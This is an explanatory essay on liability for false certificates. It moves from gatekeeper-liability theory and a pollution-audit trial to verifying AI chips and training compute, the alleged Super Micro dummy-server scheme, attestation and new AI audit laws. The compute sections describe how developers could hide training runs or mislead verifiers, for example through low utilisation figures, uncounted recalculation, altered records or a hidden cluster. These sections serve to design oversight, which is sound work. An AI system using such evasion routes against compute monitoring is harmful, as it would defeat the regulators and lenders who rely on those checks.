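Anthony De Angelis ran Allied Crude Vegetable Oil Refining Corporation in Bayonne, New Jersey, which by the late 1950s was selling more than $200 million of vegetable oil a year. In 1957 he made a deal with American Express Field Warehousing, a subsidiary of American Express. *The Great Salad Oil Swindle* (Today I Found Out, 2015) explains that in field warehousing, a company gives an outside firm control of its warehouse and stock, and the firm monitors the stock and issues receipts for it. The company can then borrow against the receipts.

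Allied went bankrupt in November 1963, and its lenders discovered that much of the oil did not exist. AgWeb's *Soybean Stunner* estimates that De Angelis stole more than $1 billion in today's money, and lists "ghost tanks" and fake receipts among his methods. Under a rule like section 7-203, an operator that issues a genuine receipt for an empty tank must cover the holder's loss, even if the borrower fooled a careful inspector. If someone else forges the receipt, the operator normally owes nothing, just as Bank of America was not liable for the forged Parmalat letter.

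According to Fortune (2024), De Angelis or his companies had already paid damages of $100,000 on three occasions over substandard cooking fat, lard and other products. An operator that has to pay for missing oil regardless of fault has good reason to check a customer's past before accepting the business.

But the operator also needs the money to pay. American Express's warehousing subsidiary was a separate company that had made a profit in only 10 of 19 years and had lost money overall, according to Fortune. Section 7-203 makes the issuer of the receipt liable but does not extend that liability to its parent. American Express did eventually contribute to a settlement with the creditors.

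### The argument for a wider rule

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. John Coffee, an American law professor, uses the word "gatekeeper" for firms that stake their reputation on verifying or certifying things for investors. He and another law professor, Frank Partnoy, both argued in the early 2000s that gatekeepers should be strictly liable up to a limit. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, gives many of the reasons. Applied to certificates, the argument is as follows:

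1. A certifier can often stop a fraud by refusing to sign, because the lender will not release the money without a letter.
2. Concern for its reputation will not always make it refuse. A reputation is an asset like any other, and a rational firm will use it up if a client offers enough.
3. The law therefore has to supply another reason to refuse. A negligence rule does this at a high cost, because a court has to decide what reasonable care required and whether the certifier took it.
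4. Under strict liability nobody has to hold that inquiry. The certifier will make every check that costs less than the losses it prevents.
5. The certifier can add the remaining risk to its fees and insure against it.

The points about prevention and reputation are reasons to make certifiers liable, but they do not show that liability should be strict. According to Partnoy, Kraakman himself supported a fault-based rule for underwriters, the banks that sell new securities to investors. The argument for strict liability therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to prove carelessness, and it can be very hard. Even in *Glanzer*, a case only about the weight of some beans, nobody proved what the weighers had done wrong.

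Strict liability would not always lead to more checking. Suppose a certifier faces a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 million loss, and an extra check would halve that chance, preventing $5,000 of losses on average. If the check costs $2,000, a strictly liable certifier will make it, even if no court would have noticed the omission. If it costs $8,000, the certifier will skip it and pay for the occasional loss. In that case strict liability only moves the loss from the lender to the certifier.

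It also matters whether the certifier can estimate how much it might owe. A warehouse operator knows roughly what the goods on its receipt are worth, so Cardozo's worry about indeterminate liability hardly arises. The same is true of a custodian that confirms a balance to one lender for one loan. An auditor whose opinion circulates among thousands of investors cannot make that estimate. Partnoy accepts that unlimited strict liability would deter too much and make gatekeeping unprofitable.

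### Two ways to limit the bill

Partnoy's *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001) proposed that experts who certify securities documents should lose the defence of having investigated properly. In return, each expert could agree in advance to pay only a stated percentage of the client's liability, subject to a legal minimum percentage. Coffee preferred a regulatory cap on liability, set at a multiple of the highest annual revenue the gatekeeper had recently received from the client.

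Suppose a certifier receives $100,000 a year from a client, and the client's liability equals the investors' losses. The table compares a cap of ten times revenue with a 10 percent share.

| Investors' losses | Certifier pays with no limit | With Coffee's cap | With Partnoy's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| $20 million | $20 million | $1 million | $2 million |
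| $500 million | $500 million | $1 million | $50 million |

Partnoy objects that Coffee's formula ignores the size of the fraud, so gatekeepers would take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. The table supports him on large frauds. His point about small frauds would be right only if the gatekeeper always had to pay the full multiple, but elsewhere he describes Coffee's multiple as a cap, and a cap never makes anyone pay more than the loss.

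His better objection is that a certifier may want to charge more to a client it suspects, but under Coffee's formula a higher fee also raises the cap. If the certifier in the table doubled its fee to $200,000, its cap would rise to $2 million.

Auditors might pay similar amounts on average under both proposals. Partnoy cites a study of 1,240 US companies in which the average annual audit fee was $1.3 million, so ten times the fee would be $13 million. Securities class actions settled for an average of about $15 million to $25 million between 2000 and 2002, excluding one settlement of $3.5 billion. These figures are more than twenty years old. Some auditors also earned far more from consulting for their clients than from auditing them, so the amount owed would depend heavily on whether consulting fees counted.

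Partnoy would apply his percentage to the damages that the client actually pays, which is a drawback for letters about collateral. A borrower that invented its collateral and went bankrupt may pay almost nothing, so 10 percent of its payment would not help the lender. The percentage would have to apply to the lender's own loss.

Coffee also worried that dishonest managers would choose gatekeepers with a low percentage, because a firm with little to lose is easier to persuade. This is Partnoy's main reason for wanting a legal minimum. A lender that asks for a letter before making a loan can protect itself better than an investor on a stock exchange, since it can refuse to lend unless the certifier accepts a high enough percentage.

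### The effect on honest clients

Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, warns that wider liability can drive away honest clients while dishonest ones stay. Gatekeepers will raise their fees to cover the extra risk, and if they cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones, they will charge everyone the higher fee.

Suppose 100 borrowers want letters and five of them are planning frauds that would each cost a lender $1 million. A strictly liable certifier that cannot identify the five has to add $50,000 to every fee. An honest borrower might value the letter at only $30,000, because it leads to a cheaper loan, and so do without it. A borrower who is about to steal $1 million will still pay. If 50 honest borrowers leave, the added charge for each of the remaining 50 has to rise to $100,000, which drives away more honest borrowers.

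Hamdani also recognises that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients. Suppose the certifier can spend $4,000 on checking each borrower and catch four of the five frauds. It must then recover $400,000 for the checks and $1 million for the remaining fraud from 96 borrowers, or about $14,600 each, and the honest borrowers would stay. His objection is therefore strongest where checking is expensive or ineffective, and weaker for a custodian, which can check its own ledger.

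If the certifier were not liable, the lenders would bear the $5 million of losses and charge all borrowers more interest, which could also drive honest borrowers away. Strict liability helps if the certifier can prevent the frauds more cheaply than the lenders can. If neither can prevent them, it mostly changes whether honest borrowers pay for the losses through the certifier's fees or through interest.

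Insurance would spread the cost of rare losses, but insurers generally refuse to pay for a policyholder's deliberate lies, so the policy might not protect a lender in the worst cases. An insured certifier also has less to lose from skipping a check, unless the insurer watches its work or raises its premium. And the losses from a single large fraud can exceed the policy's limit. Partnoy mentions an alternative, proposed by Joshua Ronen, in which third parties insure companies' financial statements. These insurers would have good reason to want a strict auditor because their own money would be at risk, whereas a company's managers may prefer a lenient one.

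### How large a penalty has to be

A certifier that considers lying will compare what it gains with what it expects to pay. Suppose a false letter earns it $200,000, and the authorities catch 5 percent of such letters. On average, the certifier pays 5 percent of the penalty for each false letter. To make lying unprofitable, that average has to exceed $200,000:

0.05 × penalty > $200,000, so the penalty must exceed $200,000 ÷ 0.05 = $4 million.

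If the court also takes back the $200,000, that counts towards the total, so the fine has to exceed $3.8 million. Catching 20 percent of false letters would lower the total to $1 million. If 5 percent are caught, Joseph Grendys's $25,000 penalty would deter only someone who expected to gain less than $1,250. The calculation ignores prison, lost customers and the fact that many people would not lie for any sum.

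A certifier who lies is already liable for fraud if the lender can prove it, so strict liability helps by removing the need to prove fault. Suppose each false letter costs a lender $3 million, 10 percent of false letters come to light, and lenders can prove fault in half of those cases. The certifier then expects to pay $150,000 per false letter under a fault-based rule and $300,000 under strict liability. If the certifier gains an amount between those two figures by lying, the lie is profitable only under the fault-based rule. But if only 5 percent of false letters came to light, the certifier would expect to pay just $150,000 even under strict liability. The law would then need a fine on top of compensation, or more inspections, to deter the same lie.

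Partnoy argues that penalties should depend on the harm to society, not on the gatekeeper's gain. Citing the economist Gary Becker, he says the expected penalty should generally equal the expected harm. The lie that does $3 million of harm and has a 5 percent chance of being penalized would then call for a $60 million penalty. For deliberate lies this seems more than necessary, because any penalty above $4 million makes the lie unprofitable. Harm is a better measure for honest mistakes, because how much checking is worthwhile depends on the harm a mistake would do.

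### When the certifier cannot pay

A $4 million penalty has less effect on a firm that owns only $1 million, because the firm can lose no more than it has. With a 5 percent chance of being caught, it expects to lose $50,000 from a lie that earns $200,000. The authorities would have to catch more than 20 percent of false letters before the firm's expected loss exceeded its gain.

With a firm like this, strict liability can even produce less care than negligence does. Suppose a check costs $15,000 and reduces the chance of a $4 million loss from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $40,000 of losses on average, so it is worth making. The firm's reasoning depends on the rule:

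| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without the check | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected payment with the check | $10,000 | $0 |
| Saving from the check | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Does the firm spend $15,000 on it? | No | Yes |

Under negligence, a firm that makes the check avoids all liability, so even a poor firm has a reason to pay for it. This assumes that a court can tell whether the firm made the check, which supporters of strict liability doubt. *Negligence-Based Proportional Liability*, an article arguing that more lenient sanctions can improve compliance, cautions against strict liability. It lists defendants who cannot pay and courts that judge with hindsight among the common situations in which harsh rules lead to more harm.

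A rule that makes certifiers pay without fault needs a guarantee of payment, such as minimum capital, compulsory insurance or a bond that the certifier deposits before it issues any certificates. Otherwise a large corporate group could issue its riskiest certificates through a subsidiary with few assets. For deliberate lies, a ban or a prison sentence affects the person who signed, even if the firm has few assets.

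Even if certifiers had to guarantee payment, clients would still choose them, so certifiers would still depend on clients for income. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) lists this dependence among the recognised flaws of gatekeeper liability. He adds that gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing.

### A trial with pollution auditors

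In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an Indian state where highly polluting factories had to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor was supposed to visit three times, measure the pollution and report to the factory and the regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. This suggests that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

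The trial covered all 473 factories in two regions that were eligible for these audits. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured the pollution again at a random 20 percent of readings, without warning the factory.
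- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the trial, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported only 7 percent of readings for particulate air pollution as above the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

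The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but auditors' readings were still more likely than the engineers' to be just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement was not simply the result of more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because the dirtiest factories released less water pollution. The small effect on air pollution and the slight rise in the share of readings within the limit could both have been due to chance. Part of the average reduction also came from a few factories under the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers limited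 the influence of the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the readings were genuine, but the size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on false reports.

The pattern makes sense given how the regulator punished factories. It usually warned a factory that it would be closed or ordered its power cut off when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but it rarely did either for small violations, so the dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report. More accurate audits might have achieved little if the regulator had ignored them.

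Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 of benefits. They note that the estimate relies on strong assumptions and that the results could weaken over a longer period if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

The trial did not test strict liability. It did not require auditors to compensate people harmed by pollution, and their pay in the second year varied by only about $350 per audit. Under the old system, auditors could already lose their certification for inaccurate reports, yet false reports were common. This fits the expectation that a severe penalty does little to deter false reports when nobody checks the readings.

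The trial also cannot show which part of the new system worked, because every factory in the group received the whole package. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when they began to be paid for accuracy in the second year. This suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts support one another. For example, if factories still chose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would keep winning business even if it faced some re-checks.

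Re-checks would suit some certificates better than others. Engineers could measure the pollution again about ten days later, and an inspector can weigh stored silver again. A second auditor would find it harder to repeat a judgement about whether a company's loans will be repaid. To find out whether strict liability adds anything to independent assignment and re-checks, researchers would need a trial in which only some auditors had to pay for their errors.

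## What can be certified about AI chips and training runs

Suppose an AI laboratory has 10,000 chips in one data centre. A lender wants proof that the chips exist, and a regulator wants to know what the laboratory has trained on them. Between them they could ask a certifier to sign any of four statements, listed here from easiest to hardest to check:

| Statement | Who could certify it | Main evidence | Readiness |
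|---|---|---|---|
| These chips are here | Inspector, data centre operator or chip maker | Physical count, tests, cameras, signed reports from the chips | Inspection works now; remote reports need more secure chips |
| These chips ran these workloads | Cloud operator, laboratory or independent checker | Usage records, repeating a sample of the work | Records exist now; independent checks need research |
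| This training run used less than a stated number of FLOP | Laboratory, with an independent checker | Model size, amount of training data, chip records | The laboratory can calculate it now; independent checks need research |
| No undeclared run took place | Nobody alone | Full accounts for every known cluster and a search for hidden ones | Partial evidence only |

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer chip, and regulators already use the total number of FLOP in a training run to measure its size. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that if training a model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and gives its developer additional duties. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP.

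### These chips are here

Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately start certifying how many chips a data centre holds, if they were let in. They would count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. Without cameras, a laboratory could rent chips for the day of the count.

An inspector who cannot test every server can test a random sample. Suppose the 10,000 chips are in 1,250 servers and the inspector tests 30. If a tenth of the servers are fakes, there is about a 4 percent chance that the sample contains none of them. If only one in a hundred is a fake, that chance rises to about 74 percent, and the inspector would have to test almost 300 servers to bring it down to 4 percent. A sample with no fakes is therefore good evidence that most of the chips are present, though a small shortfall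 could easily go undetected.

A chip could also report its location remotely by exchanging signals with servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its replies with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else. Remote checks would reveal less about a data centre than a visit does, but they probably require new chips or an added processor.

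### The dummy servers

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds servers with Nvidia AI chips, whose export to China the United States restricts. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against the company's co-founder, Wally Liaw; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to STL.News' *Super Micro Faces New Shareholder Investigation* (2026), the indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

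Prosecutors allege that the defendants set up thousands of non-working dummy servers to make it look as if the real ones had never left. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that, according to the indictment, they were trying to evade checks by Super Micro's auditors and the US government. They allegedly used a hair dryer to attach serial-number labels to the dummies. In December 2025, Sun allegedly helped arrange the dummies and lied to a Commerce Department official who came to inspect servers already in China, according to UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*.

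Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four charges, covering export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstruction of justice. The court plans to sentence him in September 2027. After the plea, Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported that Liaw denied the charges and that Chang had not yet appeared in court. Liaw's trial was due to start on November 2, but Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that it was postponed to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to Liaw's defence. Only one minor outlet reports the new date, so it is less certain than the plea. In late November, Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company* still described Liaw as having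 pleaded not guilty and reported no verdict.

Sun's plea does not establish that Liaw was involved. Super Micro is not a defendant and describes itself as a victim. In August it said an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know about the alleged scheme. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained in November of limited cooperation from Super Micro, and that the company disputes this.

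If the allegations are right, an honest inspector who compared serial numbers with a list could have certified that servers in China were still in Southeast Asia, because a serial number on a label shows only where the label is. Running a calculation on a few randomly chosen servers would have exposed the dummies, which did not work. An unannounced visit would also leave less time to set up dummies. A company that can choose a friendly auditor may be able to avoid both checks, so it is safer for the lender or regulator to choose the inspector, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

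### These chips ran these workloads

An inspector who finds 10,000 working chips still does not know what they have been used for. A cloud operator, which rents out computing power, has records of which customer used which chips and for how long. Ansari cites proposals for cloud operators to act as record-keepers and verifiers for regulators. An operator can certify the hours a customer used about as confidently as a bank can certify a balance. But it normally cannot see what the customer calculated, and like a bank, it wants to keep the customer. The laboratory knows what it calculated, but it would be certifying its own work.

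An independent checker could repeat part of the work:

1. The laboratory declares the program and data it used, and keeps snapshots of the model taken during training.
2. The checker picks some stretches of training at random.
3. For each one, the checker loads the snapshot from the start of the stretch, runs the declared program on the declared data, and compares the result with the next snapshot.

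If a tenth of the stretches of a training run are false and the checker repeats ten, the chance of picking at least one false stretch is about 65 percent. With 30 stretches it is about 96 percent. If the run had 1,000 equal stretches, repeating 30 would take 3 percent of the original computing.

The checker would need the laboratory's program, data and model, which are its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose doing the work in a data centre that both sides trust, though they admit that building one would be difficult. Even an honest repetition may not match the original exactly, because AI chips can give slightly different results each time, so the checker has to allow for small differences without accepting false work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, lists the detection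 of programs and data designed to deceive such checks as an unsolved research problem.

The laboratory might also rewrite its records after the event. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that would make this harder. Devices on every cable into or out of the data centre would calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the data passing through. The auditor would keep the hashes and the laboratory would keep the data. If the auditor later asked for a record, an altered version would not match its hash. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The design is meant to stop the laboratory from getting the results of a secret run out unnoticed, though it would not prevent the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate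 that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### What a chip's signature proves

Some processors can produce their own evidence through hardware attestation, a cryptographically signed report about a chip's identity or the software it runs. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used it to certify the results of AI safety tests. Their system runs the tests inside a protected area of a processor, which the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It works as follows:

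1. The protected area starts up, and the hardware signs a report containing hashes of the software it has loaded.
2. The laboratory and the auditor compare those hashes with the version they have both approved. If they match, the laboratory sends its model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test questions and testing program.
3. The tests run inside the protected area. Neither side sees the other's secrets.
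4. The hardware signs a second report linking the test score to hashes of the model, the questions and the testing program.

Anyone can then check that a score came from a particular model and set of tests. The auditor cannot invent a score, and the laboratory cannot have one model tested and later pass off another as the tested version.

The prototype worked but was slow. It ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens (pieces of text) a second, compared with 202 on an AI chip without the protection. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as on the AI chip, mostly because it used ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on AI chips with built-in protection could cost about five times as much as running without protection. At the time, such protection did not cover several AI chips working together, which large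 training runs need.

A valid signature shows that hardware with a particular secret key reported running particular software. Somebody still has to read the code to check that the software does what its name suggests. A report from one chip also gives no information about the other 9,999 in a cluster of 10,000.

The relying party also has to trust the manufacturer, which designs the protection and vouches for the key. If the design has a flaw, or someone has copied the key, a false report can look exactly like a true one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from several manufacturers, so readers can choose whose signature to trust. But each extra system needs a copy of the model and the test questions, and a flaw in any system could leak both.

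How much this matters depends on who might cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat current versions, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture that is good enough against a highly capable adversary. Both groups have in mind treaties between rival states, where a government might put enormous resources into deceiving the other side. A borrower pledging chips to a bank has far less money and skill, so a manufacturer's signature may be adequate for the bank even if it would not satisfy a foreign government. The manufacturer may still have a conflict of interest, because it sold the borrower the chips and may want to sell it more.

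### This run used less than 10^25 FLOP

To certify a total, the certifier needs to know about the whole training run, including work done in other data centres. The laboratory can estimate the total with a common rule of thumb, which multiplies the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion values trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

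6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the EU threshold. An outside certifier with access to the model can easily confirm its size. Confirming the number of tokens is harder and may require repeating a sample of the training.

The rule of thumb counts each calculation once, but the chips may do some of them twice. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. After a breakdown, they also repeat whatever they had done since the last snapshot. If repeated calculations bring the total to 1.5 times the declared figure, the chips performed 1.35 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold. The statement "less than 10^25 FLOP" would then be true only if repeats are excluded, so the certificate has to state whether its count includes them.

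A certifier also has to decide where a run begins. A laboratory could start from an existing model, or reuse parts of one, and count only the new training. Ansari describes both as ways to stay below a threshold. He also notes that a model can make up for less training by doing more calculation each time someone uses it, so a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24. A regulator could therefore be wrong to treat a low total as proof that the model is harmless, even if the total is accurate.

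*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for the hardware to support such a certificate. Each AI chip would be in a sealed case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. Tampering with the case would erase the secret keys. The second processors would combine their records into one signed statement that a model took fewer than a given number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain, and early versions may be less secure. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

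### No undeclared run took place

Proving that a particular workload was not run requires accounting for all the computing that was done. For a known data centre, the method is compute accounting, which checks that the declared workloads add up to what the chips could have done.

Suppose each of the laboratory's 10,000 chips can perform 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the certifier assumes 40 percent utilisation, meaning that they achieve 40 percent of that speed on average. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster could perform:

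10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

To rule out a secret run above 10^25 FLOP, the certifier has to show that other work used at least 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about two thirds of the capacity. It does not have to account for every hour, because the remaining capacity would be too small for a violation.

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 50 percent, the capacity would be 3.9 × 10^25, and the certifier would have to account for nearly three quarters of it. A laboratory that wanted to hide a run would therefore prefer the certifier to assume a low figure. Measuring the chips' power use could help check the assumption, but Baker and colleagues list predicting the best utilisation and power use for a given workload as an open research problem.

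Repeated calculations create a similar difficulty. Suppose the laboratory declares 2.07 × 10^25 FLOP of work and says that repeats raised true use by half, to 3.1 × 10^25. If that is true, the cluster had no spare capacity. If there were no repeats, about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP is unaccounted for, which is enough for a run just above the threshold. A certifier that accepts the laboratory's word could therefore miss a run it is supposed to rule out, while one that ignores repeats could accuse an honest laboratory of hiding a run. The certifier has to examine the training program or repeat some of the work to find out how much the chips recalculated.

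A simpler way to exclude many of the chips may be to limit how fast they can exchange data, since large training runs require far more data exchange than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. If 7,000 of the laboratory's chips were in such groups, the other 3,000 could perform only about 0.93 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The certifier could then rule out a run above the threshold in that period without looking at any workloads. It would still need physical access to check the connections and make sure nobody changed them.

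A training run can last longer than 90 days or use several data centres. If two clusters each have 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP of unexplained capacity, each could pass separately, even though together they could have supported a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Certifiers of different data centres therefore have to share their figures or report to the same regulator, so that the unexplained capacity can be added up.

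A certifier cannot find a hidden cluster by doing the accounts for known ones, however carefully. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. But tracking depends on reliable inspections, and the Super Micro indictment alleges that people got servers past inspections. Baker and colleagues propose adding whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. These need little new technology, though it is unclear how many violations they would catch.

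Someone planning a secret training run will choose the place where it is least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of secret runs on known clusters but only 30 percent on hidden ones, a laboratory able to build a hidden cluster would use it. A private certifier hired to examine one data centre can do little about hidden clusters. It can certify only that, for example, no training run above 10^25 FLOP took place on a specified set of 10,000 chips between two dates, and it should state the utilisation it assumed and how it counted repeats.

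## Liability for false certificates about AI compute

Courts would decide most claims over a false certificate about AI chips or a training run under the general rules on negligence, fraud and physical harm. Several legislatures have passed laws on AI audits, but those laws mostly penalise AI developers rather than the people who certify them.

None of the judgments against certifiers described so far concerned AI compute, and the US audit laws are too new to have produced any. Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028 and California's register of auditors in 2029. A private dispute over a chip count could already have ended in a settlement or a confidential arbitration. The closest public case is the Super Micro prosecution, but the government accuses those defendants of deceiving inspectors.

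### What the new laws provide

Illinois is the first US state to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. From January 1, 2028, an auditor must report each year on whether the developer has substantially complied, and the lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's outcome.

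The Act does not require the auditor or anyone else independent to check a developer's FLOP total. A developer that stays below 10^26 FLOP needs no auditor, so a false total could keep a developer out of the audit system.

The Act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It sets no penalty for an auditor that signs a false report. But the developer might be penalized if its auditor signs without doing the work, because failing to have an independent audit performed is a violation, and the state could argue that no audit took place.

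New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bans the same kinds of false statement by developers but requires no outside audit. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, and a certifier would be an obvious person to blame. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

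California passed two laws in September 2026 that deal with certifiers. Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may check the internal controls that a developer needs to comply with state law, starting in 2029. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not audit their own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They must describe any gaps in the evidence, sign a statement that they followed the rules, and keep their supporting documents for ten years. Those documents could help a lender prove carelessness. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars individual auditors only while they are working on the audit.

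A firm that merely counts chips for a bank is probably outside AB 1405, because it does not assess controls required by state law.

The other law, SB 813, lets the state designate expert "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), though no developer has to hire one. The state must consider material misrepresentations in audit reports when it sets rules for withdrawing a designation, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

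The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once training passes 10^25 FLOP, and to record the compute used. No independent party has to certify the figure, although the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. Notified bodies, the type of organization that audited PIP's breast implants, assess certain high-risk AI systems under the Act, but not the compute used for training. They must be independent of the companies they assess.

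| Law | Who can be penalised | Maximum penalty | Private claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None under the Act, but existing claims survive |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None under the Act, but existing claims survive |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | Not mentioned |
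| California SB 813 | Designated IVOs | Loss of designation | No liability merely for missing a standard |
| EU AI Act | Developers that mislead the Commission; notified bodies that breach their duties | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No right to damages under the Act |

None of these laws gives certifiers immunity. In Illinois and New York, a lender that relied on a false certificate cannot sue for a violation of the Act, but it can still sue for negligent misrepresentation or fraud.

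On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on AI safety. The companies promised to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety controls and a board committee receive the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that ignores the promise therefore breaks no rule in the accord. But if it falsely told customers or investors that an audit had taken place, they could rely on the ordinary law of deception.

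### Federal crimes

Lying to a US federal agency about AI chips can be a crime under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which covers materially false statements made knowingly and wilfully in a matter within federal jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is five years in prison in most cases. Section 1014 covers false statements knowingly made to influence certain lenders, including federally insured banks, and allows up to 30 years. It could apply to a certifier that lied to such a bank about chips pledged for a loan. It probably would not cover the same lie told to a private credit fund, though prosecutors could charge wire fraud instead.

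The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bans false or misleading statements and certifications to the Commerce Department in connection with an export or an investigation. The ban also covers statements that reach the department through someone else, such as an exporter. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The government can also seek a civil penalty of more than $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the penalty for a $50 million shipment could be $100 million. It generally does not have to prove knowledge to obtain a civil penalty.

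These offences may not cover a false report sent only to a state. An audit under the Illinois Act is not automatically a federal matter, and wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property. A certifier that lied only to help a developer avoid state regulation might escape both charges, and prosecutors would have to look for an offence under state law.

### A cloud operator signs without checking

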